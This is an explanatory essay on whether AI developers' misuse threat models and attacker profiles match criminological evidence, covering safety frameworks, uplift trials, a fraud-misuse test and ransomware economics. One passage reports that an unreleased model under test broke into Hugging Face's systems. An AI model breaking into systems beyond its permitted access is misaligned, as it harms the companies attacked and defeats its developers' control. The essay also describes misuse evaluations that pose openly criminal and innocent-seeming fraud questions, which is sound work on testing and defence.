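# Do AI misuse threat models match what is known about cybercriminals?

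## What an attacker profile is and when a mismatch matters

Before releasing large AI models, companies test whether the models could help people do serious harm, most often through cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons. Whoever designs such a test has to imagine an attacker, such as a student working alone, a criminal gang or a government laboratory. Criminologists, police forces and security firms have long studied real attackers, so the imagined ones can be compared with them. The results bear on where developers and governments should put their safety effort.

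A test starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from an AI model. The attacker profile is the part that describes the attacker's skill, money, time and organisation, and sometimes motive. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an example from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that studied how well a company must guard a trained model against theft. One of RAND's five classes of thief is a single person who is competent in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

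Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook. To measure it, researchers give one group of people the model and a similar group ordinary internet search, set both the same tasks and compare the results. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices with several leading models did biosecurity knowledge tasks about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. Uplift depends as much on the alternative as on the model, so a model may give large uplift over a library but none over an equally good model that anyone can download.

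A safety framework is a developer's published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped guide. In a framework, the company promises to add stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The company might limit access to users whose identity it has checked or, at the higher thresholds, not release the model to the public. Attacker profiles matter in practice because a threshold often takes the form "the model could substantially help a person of this skill to cause that harm", so changing the person described changes the point at which the safeguards are required.

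### Being able, wanting to, and having the chance

A crime requires motive and opportunity as well as ability. Nearly every adult could scratch a parked car with a house key and has many chances to do so, but hardly anyone does. Lack of motive keeps the number of scratched cars low, so a better key would not raise it. Lack of ability, by contrast, limits banknote forgery. Plenty of people would like the money but very few can make a convincing note, so a cheap machine that printed good ones would bring in new forgers. Other crimes depend on opportunity, such as embezzlement, which a bank clerk can commit in ways that a far cleverer outsider cannot.

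As rough arithmetic, the number of people who carry out a given attack is:

population × share who want to × share of those who get the opportunity × share of those who are able

Uplift acts mainly on the last factor, ability. In an invented example, ten people in a population of ten million want to commit a certain attack, five of them have the opportunity, and one in fifty of those is able, which gives an expected 0.1 attackers. A model that raises the share who are able from one in fifty to one in five multiplies that number by ten. If four in five were already able, even a perfect assistant could raise the expected number by only a quarter. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a test of ability measures only one of the factors in that probability.

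The sum is too simple because its factors affect each other. A profit-driven criminal, who chooses methods and targets by expected income, cost and risk of arrest, may start to want to carry out a kind of attack once it becomes cheap. Someone with a fixed grievance may instead start with the motive and spend years acquiring the skill. So the effect of the same AI model probably differs a good deal between types of attacker.

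### Three jobs for a profile

People use attacker profiles for three jobs, and what makes a profile good depends on the job.

The most obvious use of an attacker profile is to describe today's offenders. Security analysts have done this for more than a decade. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, is based on records of real incidents, so a company can check its defences against what intruders have done. A descriptive profile should be accurate about who attacks, how often, and what stops them. Zhang points out that a record of past attacks leaves out people who have not yet acted, which is a drawback for anyone testing a new model.

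A developer can also use a profile to set a precautionary trigger. If a framework names a novice with an undergraduate science degree, the developer need not believe that any such novice is planning an attack. The reasoning is that a model able to help this person carry out an attack could help a great many others do so, and that waiting to see whether one of them tries would be reckless. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025. Their decisions did not depend on how many novices were trying to make biological weapons, but on the fact that testing could not rule out the models giving such novices meaningful help.

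A good trigger fires early enough without raising too many false alarms. False alarms matter because a filter strict enough to stop a would-be attacker may also stop a biologist with an honest question. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. But a profile that describes attackers poorly can still be a good trigger, and an accurate profile can be a bad one. If the typical offender today requests little help from a model, a trigger based on that offender would fire too late.

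The remaining use of an attacker profile is to stress-test a safeguard. A tester may pick an attacker stronger than any who is likely to appear, just as engineers load a bridge beyond the traffic they expect. RAND's classes of thief suit this purpose because a company can ask which of them its security would withstand. Zhang recommends that testers match their effort to the attacker's skill, using ordinary requests to simulate an unskilled attacker and also trying to retrain the model to simulate an expert. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers paid for more computation. A test with a small computing budget therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

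Confusion starts when someone uses an attacker profile for a purpose it wasn't made for. For example, people mistake a novice profile chosen as a tripwire for a forecast that novices will attack. Critics make the same error when they reject the tripwire because no such novice has ever attacked. That evidence would refute a description of actual attackers, but not the use of a novice profile as a tripwire.

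### The misallocation argument

Safety effort is misallocated when it would prevent more harm elsewhere. The criticism that AI developers misallocate effort by preparing for the wrong attackers depends on four premises.

1. *The people who design tests assume certain attackers.* They do so even when they write no profile down, because whoever recruits the participants, sets the hours and pays for the computing has in effect described somebody. Zhang read the published frameworks of twelve developers and found the attacker sketched in detail in some and absent from others. Two laboratories may then believe that they are studying the same risk while each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". Against this premise, many tests put questions to a model with no human user present, and so measure an ability on which any attacker at all might draw.

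2. *Real attackers differ from the assumed ones in motive, organisation or constraints.* The constraints matter most where there is a bottleneck, a step that limits how much an operation can do, so that easing other steps adds little. A defender of the tests will answer that all evidence about real attackers comes from people who have already acted, whereas the point of testing is to catch attackers whom new models would create.

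3. *Developers build their tests and safeguards around the assumed profile.* A trial with novice participants yields knowledge about novices. An identity check may stop a lone amateur and let through an organisation with a convincing front. Yet a filter that blocks a dangerous request blocks it for everybody, whichever attacker its designers had in mind.

4. *A truer profile would change what developers test or block, or what they and governments fund.* The best reply is that where the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer might sensibly keep the same safeguard however few people fit the profile.

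Criminology is the natural source of evidence for the second premise, but some criminologists have noticed that their field is missing from the discussion. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) note that none of the 1,366 references in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is a criminology article. They partly blame their own discipline, writing of criminologists' "relative disengagement" from the literature on AI safety.

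The count applies only to the January 2025 edition; the 2026 edition has a different reference list, with 1,451 entries. A gap in a bibliography also does not prove that anyone's attacker profile is wrong, because knowledge about attackers can come from other fields. The 2026 list includes, for example, a paper by Sandberg and Nelson in *Health Security* on whether we should fear biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments most. The complaint still has some force. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime are scarce, partly because embarrassed victims do not report it, and criminologists have long experience of estimating unreported crime.

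### Why the fourth premise decides the matter

Even if the first three premises are true, a mismatch misallocates resources only if correcting it would change a decision. Suppose a developer has built its filters to stop lone novices, but the real attackers are organised gangs. If the developer would choose the same tests, filters and budget after correcting its attacker profile, the mistake has wasted no resources.

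A better profile would sometimes clearly change how a developer tests a model. Zhang describes two hypothetical attackers with broadly similar overall capability. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, has pursued the plan for months, and knows AI only from consumer chatbots. The other is a group of five financially motivated criminals who have at least $50,000 and good technical skill with AI, plan over days, and know little about their target. Because the researcher already understands the subject, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning and recruiting participants with real expertise for the test. For the criminals, the better test is whether a model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions. A developer who described both as a "moderately capable actor" could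 not tell from that description that they call for different tests.

Motive, though, doesn't affect which test is recommended in that example. Zhang rates attackers on six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If the graduate researcher were working for pay instead of a cause, but the six ratings stayed the same, the recommended test would too. A critic could therefore be right that developers misread what attackers want without that changing the design of the tests.

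Motive and social setting seem to matter more for funding decisions. They affect how many attackers of a given kind to expect, and what besides a model's safeguards might stop them. For example, Dupont and colleagues propose that police slow the spread of AI among cybercriminals by eroding trust in the tools sold in criminal markets. That proposal depends on knowing that attackers buy from strangers they have reason to doubt, which a profile listing only skill and money would leave out.

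A changed priority matters only if somebody can act on it. If an AI developer spends less on screening for biological misuse, the savings do not automatically go to a police cybercrime unit or a hospital's backup systems. To show that effort is misallocated, a critic has to name a better use that the people who control it could choose.

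## The attackers that developers' tests assume

Most large AI developers describe the attackers they worry about, usually in only a few words. Zhang collected every phrase that described an attacker in the safety frameworks of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. These are the main phrases.

| Developer (date of framework) | Attacker for biological and similar weapons | Attacker for cyberattacks |
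|---|---|---|
| Amazon (February 2025) | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Known weapons: people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. New weapons: "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and stronger groups | None |
| G42 (February 2025) | A person with only introductory biology | "Even a determined actor" |
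| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic (July 2024) | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing; also an expert |
| Meta (April 2026) | A range from small cells with little skill to a well-resourced group of experts | None; the yardstick is work that would take expert teams a month or more |
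| Microsoft (February 2025) | A person with a science or engineering education; an expert with a PhD | A range from a low-skilled person to a "well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background, experts, terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia (2024–2025) | None | None |

Developers broadly agree on which attackers to assume for biological weapons, but agree very little for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the lower threshold usually concerns somebody with little training, and Anthropic and OpenAI add a higher one for experts who might make something new. For cyberattacks, Amazon assumes a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, Google DeepMind assumes a state, and Meta describes the task rather than the attacker. None of the developers' descriptions mentions a ransomware gang,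 although OpenAI's "professional hackers" comes close.

Anthropic's policy described no cyberattacker, yet that spring the company withheld its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns. So a developer can make a drastic decision about misuse without a written attacker profile. This counts against the third premise of the misallocation argument, that developers build their safeguards around the attacker they assume.

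The most precise profile comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. It specifies the attacker's undergraduate education, million-dollar budget and deadline, so a tester could reproduce the conditions. But the combination is odd, because someone with that much money could hire professional hackers rather than rely on an undergraduate's skills. This does no harm in a stress test, but the profile would be a poor guide to who is likely to attack a power grid.

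Other frameworks define their attacker labels loosely. Zhang asks what separates medium skill from low skill and how much money makes a group "well-resourced", and the frameworks mostly don't specify either. Several of the same developers promise realistic tests. Meta wants to "model competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI aims to match the upper end of what attackers could get out of a model. As Zhang points out, nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing whose behaviour it should resemble. Companies that let anyone download their models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, give the least detail about attackers. Most have published no attacker descriptions, even though they cannot recall a model after release.

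### OpenAI's wording since April

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under that framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI added to its wording on 28 May 2026, when it published a companion document to show how it meets Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) still called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach.

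The companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The middle cyber tier covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to larger operations. "Small organizations" comes closer to describing a criminal gang than most of the phrases in the table. But a small organisation could also be a government espionage contractor or an activist group, and a bottleneck for one of these may not slow the others. The top tier covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, so there need not be a human attacker at all.

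For biology, a model still reaches the middle tier if it can help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a model can reach the tier even if a rival's product already helps novices just as much. The 2021 baseline makes sense for a precautionary trigger, but it would be a bad way to estimate how many more attacks the new model will cause.

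The severe harms the document addresses include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A gang could do as much financial damage by extorting $1 million from each of a thousand companies, without any one attack coming near that figure.

In August 2026 OpenAI's attention shifted from people who might misuse a model to the model itself. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company described no new human attacker, and the changes in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) include stronger barriers between research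 systems and the internet, closer monitoring of models in training, and more work on making models behave as intended.

In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, which its *Path to Astra* defines by a model's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Four weeks later, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers both misuse and misbehaving models, from research through to public release. A better profile of ransomware gangs would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the intruder was a model under test and no criminal's motive was involved.

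### How the design of a test describes an attacker

Testers have to decide what a word such as "novice" means in practice. If they recruit second-year undergraduates, they assume an attacker who has passed some exams and attended some laboratory classes, while recruiting postdoctoral researchers assumes one who can rescue a failing experiment. Zhang cites RAND researchers who warn that very small differences in participants' expertise and resources can have large and unexpected effects on the results.

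A short trial can make a model look less useful than it would be to an attacker with months to spare, because participants new to the test environment spend the start of the session finding their way around. Testers who supply software that runs a model through many steps also assume that the attacker could build or buy that software.

Even an automated test with no participants implies a certain kind of user. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote the 322 questions about laboratory problems in the Virology Capabilities Test. A user has to know enough to ask such questions, so a high score is better evidence that a model could help an experienced person than that it could help a beginner.

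The number of attempts is less visible but can change a result completely. Testers often count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a fixed number of tries, and Zhang asks whether five or a hundred tries better represents a given attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% success rate per try, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five tries and about 87% in a hundred, so the same model could look nearly harmless or highly dangerous depending on how many tries the test allows.

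The right number of tries depends partly on what the attacker loses when one fails. A criminal who tries a hundred companies may lose little when ninety-nine attempts fail, but somebody trying to make a biological weapon may lose months with each failure and risk discovery every time. So whoever sets the number of tries is making an assumption, stated or not, about what the attacker stands to lose and what they fear.

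### RAND's five tiers

The scale that developers and researchers borrow most readily comes from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect trained models from theft. Zhang lists its five tiers of "operational capacity":

1. amateur attempts
2. professional opportunistic efforts, such as the lone specialist mentioned earlier
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading institutions with cyber capabilities, such as the hacking units of capable states
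5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

RAND's researchers separated the tiers by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. Google DeepMind uses the scale to decide how well to guard a model. It reasons that the people a model would help most with biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of the third tier. Because the person who misuses a model and the person who steals it are different attackers here, a developer needs a profile of each.

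The scale suits theft but is less informative about what attackers will choose to do. A crime syndicate and a disgruntled employee share the third tier, although one may want a steady income and the other revenge. At the top of the scale, the word "top-priority" already describes how badly an agency wants the result rather than its capacity, since the agency can run a routine operation and an all-out one with the same staff.

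Others have applied the tiers to ordinary cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models ransomware by a third-tier group, among other scenarios, and also estimates how many such attackers there are and how often they attempt attacks.

### A fraud test with named offenders

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute based on three real crimes. The researchers worked with police and policy specialists and chose the crimes for their frequency and impact. In a romance scam, the offender builds a false relationship with the victim and asks for money. In a chief executive scam, the offender poses as a company's boss to get an employee to transfer funds or reveal information. In identity theft,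 the offender uses someone else's personal data.

The researchers created nine versions by crossing each offence with three types of offender: a person working alone with limited technical skills, a person working alone who knows programming or cybersecurity, and an organised group that may have specialised roles. Each version covered six stages of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims, with two questions per stage. The researchers wrote one set of questions with an openly criminal purpose and another with an innocent-sounding reason, making 216 questions in all. They put the questions to fourteen models and graded each answer on two six-point scales, one for how ready it was for use in a crime and the other for how far it improved on a web search.

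A reader learns much more about the assumed attacker from this design than from the phrase "low-skilled actor". The researchers also considered what the offender wants from the victim, such as money or personal data, which is at least part of a motive.

Yet the type of offender made little difference to how usable the answers were. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effects spanned 0.35 across offender types, against 1.92 across types of fraud and 4.82 across AI models. Text models may offer all three types of offender about the same help. But Mai and colleagues fixed every question in advance to isolate the effect of wording, so a simulated gang could not follow up a promising answer or pass it to a specialist. Real offenders probably differ more in what they can do with the replies than in the questions they ask, so a test of this kind can miss most of the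 advantage of being organised even when it includes an organised group by name.

Mai and colleagues also cite research suggesting that capability tests can misstate risk because they leave out lower costs, lower barriers to entry and the ease of repeating a crime on a larger scale. Their grades measure the quality of an answer, not whether a fraudster would earn more by using it.

### Zhang's six attributes and the five criminals

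Zhang proposes that developers replace loose labels with ratings on six attributes. Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four, which allows 12,500 combinations. The last column of the table below shows ratings for Zhang's invented group of five criminals.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The five criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into an ordinary interface | Extends what anyone can do with a model | Third of five: builds software and procedures around models |
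| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Second of five: knows the concepts and can follow a procedure |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people | Second of five: a few people under an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | What the public can use | Large, lasting facilities | Third of four: purpose-built and under the group's control |
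| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Third of five: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Second of five: a day to a week |

The ratings lead to the multi-session test mentioned earlier. Zhang would use it to measure whether a model speeds up the group's research on its target and lowers the expertise that particular attack methods require. A single question-and-answer session would probably understate what the five could do.

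Some of the tiers rest on data about actual attackers, but much of it concerns terrorists. The organisational tiers draw on a study of 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database. The main source for the money tiers is an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which would fall below $50,000 on Zhang's scale. The time tiers combine 272 American terrorism cases with records of how long hackers stayed inside networks before anyone noticed them. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data cover preparation and the hacking data cover the intrusion itself, and treats both as rough guides.

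The ratings sometimes fit criminals poorly. Zhang's five-person group uses commercially available tools and rented infrastructure, yet it receives the infrastructure rating for attackers who own and operate what they use. Zhang's own definitions suggest a lower rating, because whoever rents out a server can cut the group off. The organisation rating, by contrast, can be too low for criminals, because it describes only the people inside the group and they can also hire outside specialists. With access to a well-stocked criminal market, five people may be able to do what would otherwise take thirty.

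Motive is not one of the six attributes, but it has affected one of the ratings. Zhang gives the group a short time horizon because its members want a quick payoff. If a government paid the same five people to spy on a ministry, they might keep at it for a year with the same skills and equipment. The same test would suit two attackers with identical ratings, whatever their motives, but a change of motive will often change the ratings.

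### What the six attributes leave out

Zhang's taxonomy covers capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, and its profiles deliberately omit motive, identity and affiliation. The frameworks contain a few words that suggest motive, such as "terrorists", "malicious" and "determined", but none of the quoted phrases specifies what the attacker hopes to gain or would risk.

The most important thing the tests leave out about the five criminals is probably their existing income. Suppose, with invented figures, that they make $40,000 a week from a fraud they know well. If they spent the week attacking a manufacturer instead, they would have a 5% chance of a $400,000 ransom, or $20,000 on average. A model that doubled their chance of success would raise the average to $40,000. A tester would correctly record a large uplift, but the group would still have no financial reason to switch.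 If the model tripled their chance, the average would be $60,000, which is $20,000 more than the fraud pays. Other gangs choosing between similar amounts might switch at about the same time.

Fear of arrest could cancel that gain. If the five would give up $500,000 to avoid prison, an extra four percentage points of risk is equivalent to losing $20,000, which is enough to remove the advantage. Police could then prevent the attack without making anyone less capable. All six ratings stay the same in the example, so no one could predict from those ratings alone when the group would change its behaviour.

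Attackers who do not want money have alternatives too. To set the lowest money tier, Zhang uses the 2010 stabbing of the British member of parliament Stephen Timms, which cost the attacker at most about $75. A biology trial compares an AI model with a search engine, although a would-be killer may be choosing between a pathogen and a knife. Help with biology, however good, is of very little use to somebody who wants to hurt one politician, but it would matter far more to somebody who wanted to kill thousands of strangers.

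People with the same ratings can differ in their willingness to kill. A threshold built around a novice with a basic technical background covers a great many people. The share of them who would spread a disease is surely tiny, though hard to estimate. The five criminals might have the skill to shut down a hospital but avoid hospitals, out of conscience or because a death would bring a larger investigation. An attacker with the same ratings who wanted patients to die would target a hospital first.

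### The developers' defence

Developers can reply that a capability threshold was not meant to predict crime. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had created its framework to help it identify progress in capability and plan its response. A company can give each new model the same tasks and see whether the results change, but it has no comparable way to measure how many of its users would commit murder if they could. People with criminal plans also have reason to hide them.

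Attackers' motives also change faster than some safety decisions can. A war might lead a government to encourage hackers it used to arrest, or a gang that loses its usual income might try something more destructive. This matters most for a model that anyone can download, because its developer has to consider people who will develop a grievance years after release. A capability test at least shows what will be available to those people.

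These are good reasons to base the trigger on capability, but weaker reasons to leave motive out of everything that follows. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from biological and cyber risks, and the probability depends on how many people will try to cause harm. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize the whole industry, arguing that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because it leaves out factors such as how attackers behave.

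Motive can also be measured to some extent. OpenAI lists market analyses, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among its sources of evidence, and all three could reveal what attackers want and what deters them. A developer could add a few lines to each profile on the attacker's expected gain, likely alternative, risk of arrest and attitude to deaths, and revise them when the evidence changes. These estimates would be rough, but so are some of the existing ones. Zhang calls the highest money tier preliminary because of a lack of data.

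How much those lines would improve a decision depends on the harm. They may change little where one willing person could cause a catastrophe. But in profit-driven crime, many attackers compare ways of making money, so a profile that doesn't cover income or risk omits much of what determines their behaviour.

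## How ransomware makes money and what limits it

Ransomware is software that scrambles an organisation's files so that only the attacker can restore them. The attacker then sells the victim the key. Most gangs also copy the files first and demand money for not publishing them, and some have stopped scrambling files altogether. The business is unusually well documented for a crime, because victims hire negotiators who keep statistics, payments leave traces on public cryptocurrency ledgers, and internal records of three large gangs, Conti, LockBit and Black Basta, have leaked. We can use this evidence to ask which step limits the criminals' earnings, and therefore where help from an AI model would matter to them.

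### From break-in to payment

Few gangs do all the work themselves. An attack often starts with an access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access to others. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* cites an average price of $439 for this access in early 2026, down from about $1,427 three years before. Control over a large company's whole network still costs much more.

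The usual buyer is an affiliate, who carries out attacks with another group's software and shares the ransom. The affiliate explores the victim's network, copies valuable data and often scrambles the files. The software supplier typically takes the smaller part of the ransom, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024), and affiliates move freely between suppliers for a better commission or better software. Some suppliers charge a subscription instead, so they can profit even if no victim pays, as an analyst at the security firm Darktrace explained in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

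The victim then negotiates the ransom, often through a specialist firm. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the LockBit gang's leaked negotiations, found that affiliates offered about 20% off to victims who paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace than Bitcoin. One affiliate had moved to LockBit from another group and brought a victim's data along, so the victim then had to negotiate with LockBit.

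A ransomware gang sells its victim a decryption key and a promise not to publish the stolen data. The victim can try the key on a few files before paying, but cannot check whether the gang has deleted the data. When British police disrupted the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data from victims who had paid. *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this as a sign that criminals see lasting value in stolen data.

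Once the ransom arrives, the criminals have to launder it, usually by passing the cryptocurrency through several services before exchanging it for ordinary money. This costs them fees and leaves a trail that investigators can follow.

### What the gangs pay

The ransomware gang Conti was run much like an ordinary business. *Money Over Morals* (2023) combined the gang's leaked chats with cryptocurrency records to estimate its revenue, running costs and pay for each role. The journalist Brian Krebs, who read the same chats in 2022, found that Conti kept roughly 65 to 100 people on salary, many of them on $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Negotiators earned a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom, according to the security firm Check Point.

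Paying even 100 people $2,000 a month would have cost Conti only $2.4 million a year. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) traced $16.4 million in ransoms to the gang, which is surely an undercount. Replacing every junior programmer with an AI model would therefore have saved Conti some money, but one very large ransom could bring in as much.

LockBit let its affiliates keep about 80% of each ransom, but most of them apparently earned nothing from ransoms, even though they had paid to join. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2024 that 194 affiliates had used the service. Only 119 of them negotiated with a victim, and 39 of those apparently never received a payment, which leaves 114 with no ransom income. Lack of skill may explain why 75 affiliates never got as far as negotiating, but it is a weaker explanation for the 39 who broke in and opened negotiations without getting paid.

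The average attack earned less than the headlines suggest. Murray and colleagues cite a total of $91 million from about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, or about $53,000 per attack. They put the average payout to LockBit affiliates at about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after the police operation.

The best figures on how Black Basta's ransoms were divided come from traced payments rather than the leaked chats. Elliptic, a cryptocurrency tracing firm, and Corvus Insurance estimated in 2023 that the software supplier kept about 14% on average. The criminals behind a program called Qakbot received around 10% of the ransom when they had provided access to the victim. On a $1 million ransom that is $100,000, over two hundred times the average price of access today. Black Basta evidently thought good access was worth far more than the cheap access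 that is widely available.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, argues that anyone who attacks on a large scale has to make a profit on average across all the people attacked, including the many who yield nothing. The paper offers this as the reason most internet users come to no harm, even though most have a poor password or an outdated program somewhere. Security engineers often reason instead that an attacker needs only one weak point, so somebody will sooner or later exploit any weakness. If that were right, most users would lose money every year.

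One of their examples is a person who uses their dog's name as their bank password. Anyone who knows the name could easily rob them, but an attacker doesn't know in advance who has such a weak password, and would have to research many people to find one. If research costs $2 per person, and one person in 10,000 has such a password and $5,000 to steal, an attack on a million people would cost $2 million and bring in $500,000.

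A list of everything attackers could do is therefore a poor guide to what they will do. But an unprofitable attack can become profitable if its cost falls. If a new tool cut the cost of research to 20 cents a person, the attack would make $300,000, and the million people whom the higher cost had protected would all lose that protection at once. GuidePoint, a security firm that negotiates for ransomware victims, expects that as AI agents take over parts of break-ins, there will be more attacks on organisations once too small to be worth a human attacker's time (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

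Cost per attempt is only one limit on a criminal business. In *Silicon Den* (2021), Ross Anderson, Richard Clayton and colleagues compare cybercrime with entrepreneurship. Somebody finds a new way to make money, others copy it, and the business grows until it hits a bottleneck, such as a shortage of ways to cash out. The business may also saturate when too many criminals pursue the same victims or the victims learn to protect themselves.

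The history of ransomware fits this account quite well. According to RUSI's commentary, many of the technical parts had existed in banking malware for nearly a decade before ransomware took off in the late 2010s. The changes that made it lucrative were mostly commercial. Gangs turned from individuals to organisations, which could pay more, and divided the work among specialists. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap way to collect payment, and well-known brands helped convince victims that paying would work. *A Tale of Two Markets* found that groups working with affiliates had earned $95.7 million, while simpler operations, which were more numerous, had earned $5.5 million.

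### A formula for the profit

The limits are easier to compare in a formula:

expected profit = (break-ins × payment rate × mean payment × share kept) − costs − expected punishment

The payment rate is the share of extortion victims who pay. Expected punishment is the chance of arrest multiplied by how much the criminals would give to avoid being arrested.

Suppose an invented crew breaks into 20 organisations in three months and has time to negotiate properly with all of them. A quarter of the victims pay, the mean payment is $300,000 and the crew keeps 80% of the money. Each break-in costs $10,000. The crew would pay $5 million to stay out of prison, and its chance of arrest is 2%, rising to 3% if it attacks twice as many organisations. The table shows how its profit would change.

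| Case | Break-ins | Payers | Mean payment | Income kept | Costs | Expected punishment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5 | $300,000 | $1.20m | $0.20m | $0.10m | $0.90m |
| Twice the break-ins, no more negotiating capacity | 40 | 5 | $300,000 | $1.20m | $0.40m | $0.15m | $0.65m |
| The same, but the crew picks the 20 richest victims | 40 | 5 | $400,000 | $1.60m | $0.40m | $0.15m | $1.05m |
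| Payment rate rises from 25% to 35% | 20 | 7 | $300,000 | $1.68m | $0.20m | $0.10m | $1.38m |
| Twice the break-ins and twice the negotiating capacity, for an extra $0.10m | 40 | 10 | $300,000 | $2.40m | $0.50m | $0.15m | $1.75m |

Doubling the number of break-ins alone lowers the crew's profit. The crew pays for 20 more attacks and runs a greater risk, but the victims it has no time to deal with ignore its messages. If the payment rate rises by ten percentage points with no extra hacking, profit increases by about half.

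The table also shows two ways a gang can benefit from extra break-ins. If it has more victims than it can handle, it can choose the richest, or it can hire more negotiators and negotiate with them all. Since Conti paid its negotiators 1% or less, hiring more may not be very hard. The argument that break-ins are not the bottleneck therefore needs evidence that gangs can't easily expand the later steps, or that the extra victims wouldn't pay however well the gang negotiated.

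### Cl0p's five mass thefts

The closest thing to a real test is the record of Cl0p, a gang that specialises in stealing data from hundreds of organisations at once. It buys details of a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software, copies data from as many of the software's users as it can, then tries to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) compares five such campaigns. Coveware negotiates for victims and bases its estimates on the cases it handled.

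| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Estimated payment rate | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | Close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases | Unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Very low | Unknown |

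Cl0p's MOVEit campaign had about twenty times as many victims as its GoAnywhere campaign, but only two or three times as many paid. RUSI's commentary mentions signs that Cl0p had trouble managing so many victims, much like the invented crew with too few negotiators. But that can't be the whole explanation, because many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken and so had less need to talk to it.

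In July 2023, Coveware estimated that the MOVEit campaign might earn Cl0p $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a few very large payments. If so, breaking into a huge number of organizations was worthwhile even at a payment rate of 2.5%, because it gave Cl0p more chances of hitting a victim willing to pay millions.

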